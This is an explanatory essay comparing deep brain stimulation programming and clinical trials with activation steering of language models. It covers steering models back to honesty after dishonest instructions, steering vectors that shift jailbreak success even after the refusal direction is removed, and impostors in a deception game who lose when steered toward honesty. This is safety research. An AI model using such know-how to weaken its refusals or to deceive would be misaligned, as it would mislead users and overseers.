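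The corresponding move in a network can be very short. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Steering towards compassion worked best at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, adding the same vector to every token at high strength severely damaged coherence. A team that finds poor coherence at one layer should therefore test slightly earlier layers before giving up on that part of the network.

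### Aiming the field

Directional leads let the clinician turn the current away from a sensitive structure while stimulating at the same level of the lead. *Directional Deep Brain Stimulation Programming in Parkinson's Disease and Essential Tremor Patients* describes a centre where this was the main reason for using single segments. Of 12 patients with Parkinson's disease, seven switched to single segments because of side effects from the internal capsule, and three because single segments controlled symptoms better.

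*Directional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports the results of PROGRESS, a trial that enrolled 234 patients. Researchers measured each patient's therapeutic window with ring and with directional stimulation, in random order. Neither the patient nor the examiner knew which was on. The window averaged 2.11 mA with ring stimulation and 2.98 mA with directional stimulation, and it was wider with directional stimulation in 183 of 202 patients.

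However, stimulation improved motor scores about as much in both periods, by 42.4% after three months with the ring and 43.3% after three months of directional stimulation. Raising the current at which side effects begin helps only patients who would otherwise have side effects before receiving enough current. More patients preferred the directional period (102 of 193, against 50 for the ring), but everyone had the ring first, so some may have preferred the second period because their treatment had had more time to stabilize.

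A smaller trial suggests that directional stimulation can also lose some of the benefit. In *Randomized crossover trial on motor and non-motor outcome* (2024), 19 patients tried both ring and directional stimulation. Directional stimulation gave similar immediate relief at 30% lower intensity. But after three weeks of continuous use, motor scores had improved with ring stimulation and worsened with directional stimulation, and some patients needed a higher intensity to regain the benefit they had with the ring. A setting that looks more efficient in a single session may therefore be too weak for daily life.

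*Hardware Sophistications in Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Hariz and Blomstedt, 2026) compares published results from 803 patients with older ring leads and 918 with newer directional systems. Within a year of surgery, motor scores had improved by 53% with the older leads and 38% with the newer ones. Much of that gap arises because the earlier patients were more severely ill before surgery (50.9 points against 42.1), and the two groups reached similar scores under stimulation (23.9 and 25.4). Hariz and Blomstedt accept that directional leads can relieve side effects such as slurred speech in some patients, but they doubt that this justifies the extra work and cost, and they call for a blinded randomised trial. *Directional versus ring-mode deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (ten Brinke, Jergas and colleagues, 2023) is the protocol for such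 a trial.

Besides pairing contacts, the clinician can use interleaving, which alternates rapidly between two contacts with different settings. Interleaving uses more energy, and the evidence for it comes mostly from case reports and small studies.

### Avoiding a region or a direction

Software can now shape the field automatically. In *Validation of automated image-guided programming in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease*, Umemura, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) tested a program that takes a target region and one or more regions to avoid, and divides the current among the contacts accordingly. The 13 patients were already doing well on settings that clinicians had chosen by hand from images. The researchers kept amplitude, pulse width and frequency the same and let the program change only the field's shape.

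In the first test, the program targeted the subthalamic nucleus (STN) and avoided the internal capsule. Four patients clearly worsened and immediately returned to their old settings. Eight of the other nine switched back within a week, and one kept the new settings because speech had become easier. In the second test, at least two months later, the program avoided the red nucleus and the substantia nigra instead. Three patients developed tremor soon after the switch, and all 13 returned to their old settings within two weeks.

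The average motor score rose by only about three points in each test, which was not statistically significant, but some reactions were severe. One man's score went from 20 to 42 in the first test as he became rigid and unable to move. He recovered promptly once the researchers restored his old settings.

Umemura and colleagues think the program needs to favour the upper outer part of the STN, where the manual settings had concentrated the current. The program also used nearly every contact and made some of them positive, which confines the field, so the unchanged amplitude may have stimulated too little of the useful tissue. The test also favoured the old settings because it included only patients who were stable on them.

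Steering researchers have tried something similar with directions. Li and colleagues wanted to stop vectors for ordinary traits from changing how often a model gave in to jailbreaks, so they removed the part of each vector that lay along the model's refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The new vector v′ is at right angles to r, so at the steered layer it no longer pushes the model towards or away from refusal. Most of the unwanted change in jailbreak success remained. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one simple kind of jailbreak shifted by an average of 20.6 percentage points with the original vector and 17.4 with v′.

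Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, in which case removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also recreate the removed part. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, suppose refusal lies along the first coordinate and the steering vector is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the overlap with refusal leaves (0, 0.8). If a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the cleaned vector ends up with a refusal component of 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the original vector.

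Just as a stimulation field that looks right on a scan can still make a patient worse, a steering vector orthogonal to the refusal direction can still change a model's refusals. Removing the overlap is easy enough to try, but a team has to measure the protected behaviour afterwards. It should also check the intended effect, because the removal shortens the vector and may take away part of the trait the vector was meant to produce.

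### Shorter pulses and narrower sites

In the CUSTOM-DBS trial, Steigerwald and colleagues found that halving the standard pulse width widened the therapeutic window, and symptom relief was no worse. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* describes an earlier study by Reich and colleagues in which the window grew by an average of 182% with 30 μs pulses and shrank by 46% with 120 μs pulses.

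Shorter pulses need a higher amplitude. In Reich and colleagues' study, controlling rigidity took an average of 1.6 mA at 60 μs and 2.9 mA at 30 μs. The review reports that the shorter pulses needed less energy, but its own formula gives a 64% increase for these averages. Energy rises with the square of the amplitude and in proportion to the pulse width, so the ratio is (2.9/1.6)² × ½ ≈ 1.64. (The charge in each pulse fell from 96 to 87 nanocoulombs.) The same energy calculation for CUSTOM-DBS gives a 13% decrease. Halving the pulse width saves energy only if the amplitude rises by less than about 41%.

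Networks have no pulse width, but steering a few attention heads or features serves a similar purpose because it acts on fewer pathways than adding a vector to the whole residual stream. This narrower steering has not reliably prevented side effects. For example, Sprejer and colleagues found that steering selected features reduced Llama-8B's accuracy.

### Stimulating only when needed

Adaptive DBS usually adjusts the current according to beta power. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. With a single threshold, the stimulator responds quickly whenever beta power crosses a set level. With two thresholds, it adjusts the current every few minutes to follow the slower rise and fall in beta power that comes with each dose of levodopa. If a patient's beta power ranged from 10 to 20 units, a typical single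 threshold would be 15, and a typical pair would be 12 and 18.

Medtronic (2025) announced European and British approval of its adaptive system in January 2025, six weeks before the US approval. The main evidence comes from the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The trial enrolled 68 patients who were stable on continuous stimulation and measured the hours when their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. The adaptive settings met the trial's goal for 91% of patients when they used two thresholds and 79% when they used one.

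That goal was easy to meet. The researchers counted a patient as a success if they lost less than two good hours a day on adaptive stimulation, and they set this limit after the fact. With two thresholds, 22 patients did better than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. With one threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse.

The evidence on side effects is weaker still. All but one of the side effects attributed to stimulation disappeared while clinicians were adjusting the system, and 45% of the patients who continued into the long-term phase reported fewer side effects than before. But these patients knew they were receiving adaptive stimulation, and the trial had no parallel group on continuous stimulation. About a third of those enrolled had also dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate the adaptive settings or their brain signal was too poor.

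### Moving activations only as far as needed

Conditional steering follows the same principle. Some methods decide once per prompt whether to steer, while Herbster and colleagues decide separately for every token and limit how far steering moves each token's representation.

They first had the model answer 50 prompts under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations. This gives a direction v of length one and a boundary m. Each token's reading is ρ = h·v, and a token with a reading below m counts as dishonest. They compared three methods:

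- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target-point steering changes only tokens below m and moves them all to a chosen point s, so that h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens below m, but reflects them across the boundary, so that h′ = h + 2(m − ρ)v at its basic strength.

Capping, which Lu and colleagues used along their assistant direction, moves a reading only as far as the edge of its normal range. The next table uses invented numbers to compare all four methods on three tokens. Honest tokens average 4, dishonest ones average −4, the boundary is 0, the target point is 4, and the normal range begins at 2. Uniform steering adds 8, the distance between the averages.

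| Reading before steering | Uniform | Target point | Mirror | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uniform steering pushes the third token, which was already honest, to 11, far outside the model's normal range. The other methods do not change it.

All three of Herbster and colleagues' methods made the model much more honest or compassionate despite its instructions. They scored similarly at their best settings, but their side effects differed. Uniform steering lowered performance on all three tests of general ability, even at the strengths chosen for deployment. Mirror steering preserved ability best, and target-point steering did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty. Uniform steering also caused the most repetition in long conversations, and in emotional ones the model became less coherent over ten turns.

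The selective methods were also less sensitive to the choice of layer and strength. Small changes in either sharply reduced the effect of uniform steering. On MASK, a separate test of honesty, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target-point steering and to 75.5% with mirror steering.

Selective steering can still suppress behaviour that someone wants. Herbster and colleagues had models play a game in which hidden impostors must lie to win. When they used target-point steering to make only the impostors more honest, the impostors' share of wins fell from 51% to 5%. A safety team would consider this a success, but it is a serious side effect for anyone who wants the model to play the game.

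### When the signal stops tracking the behaviour

Selective methods depend on the signal that triggers them. In Parkinson's disease, beta power tracks slowness and rigidity better than it tracks tremor, and across patients it explains only 17–20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms. It may track changes within one patient more closely, which is what an adaptive stimulator needs. But the signal changes with medication and as the disease progresses, so clinicians have to review the stimulator's thresholds.

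Movement and heartbeats can contaminate the recording and make the stimulator respond when it shouldn't. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* reports such errors among eight patients who tried a commercial adaptive system, although six chose to keep it. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous stimulation for any patient without a reliable signal.

Herbster and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama. Text unrelated to honesty often gave readings near or below the boundary, so target-point steering moved many tokens that needed no correction, which lowered the model's general ability. Mirror steering was safer because it barely moves a token just below the boundary, while target-point steering moves it all the way to s.

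False triggers matter most when the unwanted behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of tokens are dishonest and a probe flags 90% of those, but also 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 tokens, it would flag 90 dishonest and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the interventions would be unnecessary.

The opposite failure is harder to notice because if the model becomes dishonest in a way the probe does not detect, steering is not applied and the readings look normal. A team cannot detect the problem from readings taken after steering either, because target-point steering sets the reading for every corrected token to s whether or not the answer becomes honest. The team therefore needs a separate measure of the behaviour, such as checking answers against known facts.

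Constant steering is a less attractive fallback than constant stimulation is in DBS, because uniform steering damaged the model's abilities the most. If the trigger is unreliable, the team may do better to switch steering off and use another safeguard.

### Misplaced leads and poor directions

When a lead lies a few millimetres from its target, programming can correct part of the error. On a lead with 0.5 mm gaps between contacts, moving to the next contact shifts the centre of stimulation by 2 mm along the lead. Errors to the side are harder to correct because, although a directional segment can push the field towards the target, the tissue next to the lead still receives the strongest current.

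Monje and colleagues cite a 2024 study of patients who had responded poorly to DBS. After clinicians used images to help reprogram their stimulation, 37% changed to directional stimulation, and motor scores improved by 5 points, or 22%. Reprogramming is therefore worth trying before operating again. A side effect doesn't by itself prove that the lead is in the wrong place. For example, widened pupils and sweating on one side are common during test stimulation and soon fade. But if no combination of contacts relieves the symptoms without serious side effects, programming can't help, and the remaining options are to replace the lead or stop stimulating.

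Adjusting the strength won't fix a poor steering direction, just as it won't fix a misplaced lead. But a direction is far easier to replace than a lead, so researchers have no reason to leave that until last. Adding examples can be enough, as it was for Bas and Novak's vegan persona. Herbster and colleagues think better training examples and a careful choice of layer explain much of their advantage over earlier attempts to steer for honesty. They reduced dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% in one of those attempts.

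A steering direction can still work after the model changes. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target-point steering with the original model's direction raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4%. This result comes from one direction in one model, so a team should test an old direction on the changed model before deciding whether to replace it.

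### A standard for reducing side effects

When steering causes a side effect, the team should change one thing at a time and repeat all the side-effect measures after each change. They should abandon a site if side effects still begin at or below the steering strength needed for the intended effect. This approach is an inference from the clinical and laboratory results, and nobody has compared it with other ways of adjusting steering.

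Umemura and colleagues could attribute their patients' decline to the new field because they had changed nothing else. Their study also shows a problem with the rule, since the old amplitude may have been too low for the new field. After changing the layer, direction or method, a team should remeasure the onset threshold and ceiling before comparing the new setting with the old one. Otherwise it may reject a good site because the strength was wrong.

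The whole panel is necessary because a remedy can have side effects too. Target-point steering preserved Llama's ability when the goal was compassion but not when it was honesty, so a team that had tested only compassion would have missed the loss. A round takes about three hours for Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours, so six rounds of changes would take less than a day. At the usual 5% level, three or four of the 67 will probably appear to change by chance in each round, so the team should check any apparent change on new prompts before acting on it.

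The team should also decide in advance how many changes it will try. A site has failed if, after those changes, every strength that achieves the smallest worthwhile effect also causes more than the acceptable harm. The team can then move to its reserve layer and build a new direction for it. If that layer fails too, the team should return to the prompt or fine-tuning it considered at the start.

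## Testing the intervention before relying on it

A team's test results probably make its steering look better than it is, because the team used the same results to choose the layer, the strength and the remedy for side effects. Before relying on steering for safety, the team needs to stop changing the settings and run a separate test.

Psychiatrists learned the value of a controlled test when they tried DBS for depression. In early studies without a control group, about half of patients responded. Two trials that compared real stimulation with sham stimulation found almost no difference between them.

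### Early results in depression

*Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes the first trial, in 2005. Six patients whose depression had resisted other treatments received leads in the subcallosal cingulate, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes. After six months, four had responded, which usually means a depression score has fallen by more than half. Three were in remission or close to it.

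The studies that followed were also open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew the stimulator was on. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017) puts the response rate in these studies at about 50% after six months. The patients had typically tried at least four antidepressants without success, and their current episode had lasted about five years on average, so spontaneous recovery seemed an unlikely explanation.

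### Two trials with a sham group

The same paper reports the results of BROADEN, a trial at the same brain site. All 90 patients had the operation, and a computer then assigned 60 to active stimulation and 30 to six months with the stimulator off. Both groups attended similar programming visits. One programmer at each hospital knew who was in which group, but the patients and the rest of the team did not.

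*A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues, 2015) reports a smaller trial, RECLAIM, of stimulation at the ventral capsule/ventral striatum.

| | BROADEN | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded period | 6 months | 16 weeks |
| Fall in score that counted as a response | 40% | 50% |
| Response with active stimulation | 12 of 60 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
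| Response with sham | 5 of 30 (17%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

Both trials had planned to enrol more than 200 patients, but each failed a futility analysis, an interim calculation of whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of success.

The BROADEN researchers had expected 40% of patients to respond with stimulation and at most 18.5% without, a gap of at least 21.5 percentage points. The observed gap was about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +20. An effect as large as they had hoped for is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

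*The ventral capsule and ventral striatum* reports that average depression scores in RECLAIM fell from 37.7 to 29.7 with stimulation and from 36.4 to 27.4 with sham. Without a sham group, the researchers could easily have attributed the 8-point improvement to stimulation.

### Why the trials may have failed

The electrodes in BROADEN may have missed the useful tissue. Experts chose contacts from scans by their distance from a target point, and nobody formally tested whether stimulation had an immediate effect. A separate study of 16 patients, summarised in NEJM Clinician, used tractography, which maps nerve pathways from diffusion MRI. In every patient who responded, stimulation had activated the same three pathways on both sides of the brain. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* cautions that nobody outside the original group had yet replicated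 the effects of stimulating the point where these pathways meet.

Programmers may also have had too little time to find good settings. Of those 16 patients, six had responded at six months and 12 at two years. BROADEN's programmers started at 4 mA and could move to 6 mA, then 8 mA, then a second contact, but only when a patient's score had fallen by less than 10% since the previous rating. They could not change the pulse width or frequency, or adjust anything after the first ten weeks.

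But more time alone did not solve the problem. In BROADEN, patients who had first received sham stimulation did not improve significantly after six months of real stimulation. In RECLAIM, between 20% and 27% of patients met the criterion for response at each check over two years.

Another possibility is that the patients were too ill to benefit. Those in RECLAIM had been ill for 25 years on average, and their current episode had lasted 11 years, according to NEJM Clinician. BROADEN's patients also had more chronic depression than those in the earlier studies.

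These explanations don't account for the improvement in the sham groups. Surgery, hope and months of close attention can all lower a depression score. *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression* describes 16 patients who received leads at another brain site. They improved after the operation whether or not the stimulator was on, although active stimulation brought further improvement. *Closing the Loop* suggests that intense research care may explain part of the response in the most successful open-label work.

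### Optimising first and randomising later

In a 2016 trial, Bergfeld and colleagues adjusted the stimulation for up to 52 weeks in an open-label phase. *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression* reports that 10 of the 25 patients responded. Sixteen patients then entered a crossover phase and received active and sham stimulation in random order. Their average depression score was 13.6 with active stimulation and 23.1 with sham.

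This is good evidence that the current had an effect, but nine of the 25 patients are missing from the comparison. The comparison also measures the effect of switching off an established treatment, which may differ from the benefit of starting it. And a patient who suddenly feels worse may guess that the stimulator is off.

A crossover trial may not show a benefit either. In *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus*, eight patients tried four fixed settings at a different site. None responded during the blinded phases, and the patients tolerated the fixed settings poorly.

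Whether DBS works for depression is still an open question. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites an analysis in which half of 275 patients responded in the long term, but notes that no regulator has approved DBS for depression. Abbott plans to enrol 100 people in TRANSCEND, a new sham-controlled trial of DBS in the subcallosal cingulate, according to *Abbott Launches Clinical Study for New Depression Treatment*. Mount Sinai's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)* lists an end date of April 2029.

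Small open-label studies continue to produce striking results. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients in a Chinese trial responded to a system that adjusts its own stimulation, and five went into remission. The trial had no control group, and five out of six is compatible with a true remission rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

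### What a good programming trial contains

Trials that compare two ways of programming a stimulator are closer to what a steering team needs, because every patient already has a working implant. *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (Brandt, Piotrowsky and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for such a trial in Cologne. The trial compares contacts chosen from images with contacts chosen by test stimulation in 30 people with Parkinson's disease.

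Each patient uses each setting for a week, in random order. Both settings use the standard pulse width and frequency, and a blinded examiner starts both at 0.5 mA above the level that relieves rigidity. This prevents one method from looking better just because its current was set higher. Patients then fine-tune the amplitude for three days and keep it fixed for the next three.

One team member draws the order from sealed envelopes, chooses the image-guided contacts and handles the programming devices. The patients and the other staff don't know which setting is active, and the raters score movement from videos.

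The main outcome is which week the patient preferred, and patients can decline to choose. Preference can reveal problems that a movement score misses, as it did when StimFit's patients scored almost as well as usual but were less satisfied. The team asks for a preference even if a patient doesn't finish a week, so the results still include the patients who did worst. Patients can also return to their old settings at any time with a remote control.

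The researchers calculated that 27 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a preference split of 70% to 30%, and added three to allow for dropouts. A smaller difference could go unnoticed. One week may also be too short, since in the earlier crossover between ring and directional stimulation, a disadvantage of directional stimulation appeared only after three weeks.

The old settings are useful as a baseline as well as for safety, as a smaller trial in Würzburg shows. *Reduced Programming Time and Strong Symptom Control Even in Chronic Course* (Lange, Steigerwald and colleagues, 2021) compared the same two approaches in ten patients for four weeks each. Average movement scores were almost identical, at 18.3 with test stimulation and 18.4 with images. The patients had scored 17.2 on their old settings, so it is unlikely that the new settings scored alike because both were poor.

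The stimulators' logs also showed that patients spent 86–89% of the time on the assigned settings. They switched back mainly because of slurred speech or trouble walking. At the end, four of the ten patients preferred their old settings, three preferred one of the new settings, and three preferred the other. Lange and colleagues estimate that it would take 44 patients to show that the image-guided method is no worse.

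### Turning a clinical trial into a steering test

A researcher can compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt directly, because a model has no placebo effect and does not recover with time. Steering still needs controls, because any disturbance to the activations can change an answer and the judge's expectations may bias the assessment.

| Clinical practice | Steering test | Mistake it can catch |
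|---|---|---|
| Sham stimulation | Unsteered answers and random directions of equal length | Crediting the direction with the effect of any disturbance |
| Blinded raters | Judges who don't know the condition | Scoring what the judge expects to see |
| A blinded phase after optimisation | Prompts that nobody used for tuning | Mistaking a lucky setting for a good one |
| Amplitudes set by one rule | Methods compared at equal coherence | Rewarding the method that damages the text most |
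| Outcomes defined in a protocol | Thresholds fixed in advance | Changing the goal to fit the result |
| A week of ordinary life | Tests in the real setting of use | Assuming that a result in chat applies to agents |
| Old settings on the remote control | The previous configuration kept ready | Having no quick way back |

### Random directions

Wang and colleagues paired every steering condition with a random direction of the same size, which is how they found that steering at their probe's best layer did no better than a random disturbance. The control also changes the result for the four middle layers, where the joy vector's advantage was 0.65 over a random vector and 0.55 over unsteered answers.

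Ong and colleagues found that steering in random directions changed their judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, so the much larger side effects they counted as significant were unlikely to come merely from disturbing the network.

One random direction is not enough for a comparison, because some affect a behaviour more than others. Pinto used at least five in each experiment. A steering vector that is no better than random will still beat five random directions by luck one time in six. With 19 random directions, the chance falls to one in 20, the usual 5% significance level.

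Outperforming random directions is also fairly easy. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016, so a random vector overlaps very little with any particular concept. A vector that outperforms random ones has a specific effect, but not necessarily through the intended concept. A team that wants its model to agree less with false claims should therefore also test a vector for general rudeness or negativity. If that vector works just as well, the team may have made the model disagreeable instead of accurate.

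### Judges and new prompts

The judge should be blind to the condition, as in the layer sweep and the search for side effects. Blinding can fail if steered answers have a recognisable style, so the team should also ask the judge to guess which ones are steered. If the guesses are much better than chance, expectation may have influenced the scores.

It helps if the judge is separate from the steered model. Wang and colleagues also checked their classifier's scores against those of a second judge, GPT-5.5. Heyman and Vandeputte used judges' scores when training their steering method. A team that trains this way should use a different judge for the final test, since the method may have learned to produce whatever the training judge scores highly.

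User preference, the main outcome in Cologne, needs to be used more carefully when evaluating steering. Blind comparisons by users can reveal that answers have become cold or unhelpful, but many users may prefer a model that agrees with them. When a vector is meant to reduce false agreement, preference should therefore be used to check for side effects rather than to measure success.

The prompts have to be new because a search tends to pick settings that scored well by chance. Suppose a team tests 50 equally good settings, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the top-scoring setting will appear 4.5 points better than it is. New prompts remove this bias, as long as the team doesn't return to tuning after seeing the results.

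BROADEN similarly required patients to score as severely depressed at three visits before surgery, without notable improvement between them, to avoid recruiting people who were briefly at their worst. Ong and colleagues checked their results by rebuilding the whole map of side effects from two separate sets of prompts. The two versions correlated at 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model, so the broad pattern is more reliable than individual entries.

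### Equal coherence and missing answers

The final test should compare methods at equal coherence, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for steering and prompting. Discarding incoherent answers is not an adequate substitute, because the results then cover only the cases in which steering did not break the model. Pinto started with 200 test items per experiment and dropped any answer that was incoherent or impossible to classify. In one experiment that otherwise met the study's conditions, only eight pairs of answers remained at the worst strength. Dropping answers may be reasonable when the aim is to locate a curve, but a safety test needs to count them.

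BROADEN took the stricter approach of counting patients with no depression scores in months 4 to 6 as non-responders. A steering team can likewise count incoherent answers as failures instead of dropping those prompts from the total.

### Rules fixed in advance

The team has already written down the smallest worthwhile effect and the largest acceptable harm. It should now add the number of prompts and how it will analyse the results. Pinto fixed many such rules in advance, and they led to several disappointing outcomes. The rules excluded what would have been the largest upward shift between chat and agents. Pinto also reported that a method for predicting such shifts failed on new data.

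An audit of the same study shows that written rules are not enough. One rule required each steering vector to outperform random directions before an experiment could count, but the code never ran that check. When Pinto applied it later, one experiment failed it, which did not affect the main conclusion. The audit also found that a measure meant to be independent of answer length was correlated with length. A team should therefore test its analysis on artificial results that ought to fail, and confirm that the analysis rejects them.

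### How many trials a rare harm needs

The tests so far show whether steering has the intended effect. Showing that it does not cause a rare harm usually takes many more trials. If a harm occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

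| Independent trials without a failure | Rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 19 | 15% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row matches a real case. The Paris doctors who saw stimulation cause sudden depression in one patient had tested 19 others without seeing it. If they had tested only those 19, they could not have ruled out a rate of 15%.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm and on how often people use the model. With a million conversations a day, it would mean up to 1,000 failures daily. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the true rate could be as high as about 0.16%, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures.

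The team needs more trials if the judge misses some harmful answers. With a judge that recognises only 80% of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.125% after 3,000 trials with none flagged, so the team needs about 3,750 such trials to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

### Why correlated prompts weaken the guarantee

The formula assumes that trials fail independently of one another. If a team writes ten versions of each of 300 prompts, the 3,000 answers give much less information than 3,000 independent trials would, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the other nine safely too.

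Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Here m is the number of versions of each prompt, and r is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and r = 0.3, 3,000 answers are equivalent to only about 810 independent trials, and a rate of 0.37% remains possible. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the answers are equivalent to 300 trials, and the team can rule out only rates above 1%. Repeating an identical prompt adds nothing if the model always outputs its most probable next token.

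Ong and colleagues calculated their uncertainty from the number of prompts rather than the number of answers, because 20 answers to one prompt are not 20 independent tests.

Correlation can be harder to see when one person or one language model writes all the prompts, since the prompts may all miss the same failures. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the test, not a user's search for the one wording that makes the model fail. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore needs a separate test in which people or models search for such wordings.

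### Testing the layer-16 setting

In the invented example, the team has chosen layer 16 and a strength of 0.10 to make its model agree less with false claims. The team now fixes these settings and requires agreement to fall by at least 10 percentage points. It tests each condition on 1,000 new prompts and adjusts the alternative prompt so that the answers it produces are as coherent as the steered ones.

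| Condition | Agreement with false claims in chat |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% |
| 19 random directions | 27–32% |
| Alternative prompt | 21% |
| Steered | 15% |

Steering lowers agreement by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 19, so even the lower end meets the target. It also beats every random direction and the prompt.

The result is worse when the model works as an agent, with agreement falling only from 24% to 18%. The interval for this 6-point drop, about 2 to 10 points, lies just below the target. The onset threshold for agents must be above 0.10, so the team needs to retune the strength for them and test it again on new prompts. Until then, the team can make a claim only about chat.

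The team also worries that a model steered to disagree might reject something true. The most serious case would be rejecting a user's correct warning that a combination of drugs is dangerous. So the team writes 3,000 separate prompts containing such warnings, covering different drugs and situations. If the steered model accepts all of them and the judge makes no mistakes, the team can exclude a failure rate above about 0.1% for similar warnings in chat. If it had instead reworded 300 warnings ten times each, the same result might have excluded only failure rates above 1%.

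### A standard for relying on steering

Before relying on steering for a safety claim, the team should freeze every setting and pass a blinded test on new prompts, under the conditions in which people will use the model. The test should include unsteered answers, at least 19 random directions and the best alternative at equal coherence, and the team should write down the thresholds beforehand. Clinical trials and the recent steering experiments support each part of this procedure, but nobody has shown that the complete procedure predicts safety after release.

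The team should claim only what its tests support. For the invented model, it could say that steering at layer 16 and strength 0.10 lowers agreement with false claims in chat by at least 11 points, and that the steered model rejects correct drug warnings less than 0.1% of the time. These results would not show that steering makes the model honest or that the steered model is safe to use as an agent.

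If the team can't run enough independent trials to rule out an unacceptable rate of harm, it should not rely on steering alone to prevent that harm. When the stakes are high, people outside the team should write the final prompts and run the test, because the team's own prompts are likely to reflect the failures it has already thought of. The team should keep the previous configuration available and record each time someone switches back to it and why.

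## Following the intervention over time

A setting that passes its final test can still fail months later, because a patient's disease may advance or a developer may replace the model that a steering vector was built for. Clinicians see DBS patients for years after surgery to catch such changes. The evidence on steering covers much shorter periods, usually one answer or one conversation.

### When effects appear and fade

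How soon a clinician can judge a new setting depends on the symptom. Rigidity responds within a minute, so a clinician can compare several settings in one visit, but slowness of movement can take days to improve fully.

Dystonia can take even longer to respond. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders*, jerky dystonic movements often ease within minutes, but fixed abnormal postures can take several months to improve. These postures also take longer to return once the stimulator is off, although some patients have a severe rebound. Because of these delays, a clinician who changed the settings every week couldn't tell which ones had helped.

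Gait is less predictable. Some studies found that stimulation at 60–80 Hz reduced freezing only briefly, some found that the benefit lasted as long as ten months, and others found no benefit. Mood can change within seconds, as it did in the Paris patient. Apathy and depression also sometimes appear weeks after a patient stops taking dopamine medication, and are then easily mistaken for effects of the stimulation.

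Steering takes effect on the next token the model produces. Switching it off mid-conversation does not remove all of its effects, because the answers produced under steering stay in the model's context. Comparing steering on and off therefore requires a fresh conversation for each condition.

### Follow-up visits

At the centre that Rigon and colleagues describe, clinicians switch on the stimulator about three weeks after surgery. They see patients monthly at first and later every four months, usually for 20–40 minutes. At three years, the researchers recorded each patient's drug dose, stage of disease, daily activities and complications, and scored movement with medication on and off and with stimulation on and off. In their registry study, Aldred and colleagues also collected side effects, device settings, and the patient's and clinician's separate impressions of how much had changed.

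A movement score means little without the drug dose. In one of Rigon and colleagues' three patients with a lead outside the STN, the score off medication had improved by 16 points, but the daily drug dose had risen by the equivalent of 528 mg of levodopa.

Between visits, patients can adjust the amplitude with a remote control, within limits that the clinician sets. Patients in the VANTAGE study fine-tuned their own current, and their motor scores improved by more than 60%, above the usual result for ring electrodes. The study had no randomised comparison, so its newer leads may explain the improvement. The limits should lie well inside the therapeutic window. For example, if benefit begins at 2 mA and side effects at 4 mA, a range of 2.3 to 3.3 mA leaves a margin at both ends.

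A developer could similarly let users choose how blunt a model is. If the steering serves safety, the lowest strength users can select has to stay above the onset threshold, or they can turn the protection off.

### Long-term results

The table gives Rigon and colleagues' average scores for 35 patients, where higher scores mean worse symptoms. The scores show both how much benefit lasts and how the disease advances despite treatment.

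| Condition | Total, before surgery | Total, 3 years | Axial, before surgery | Axial, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medication or stimulation | 39.1 | 43.8 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Stimulation only | – | 25.8 | – | 7.0 |
| Best available treatment | 18.7 | 18.1 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

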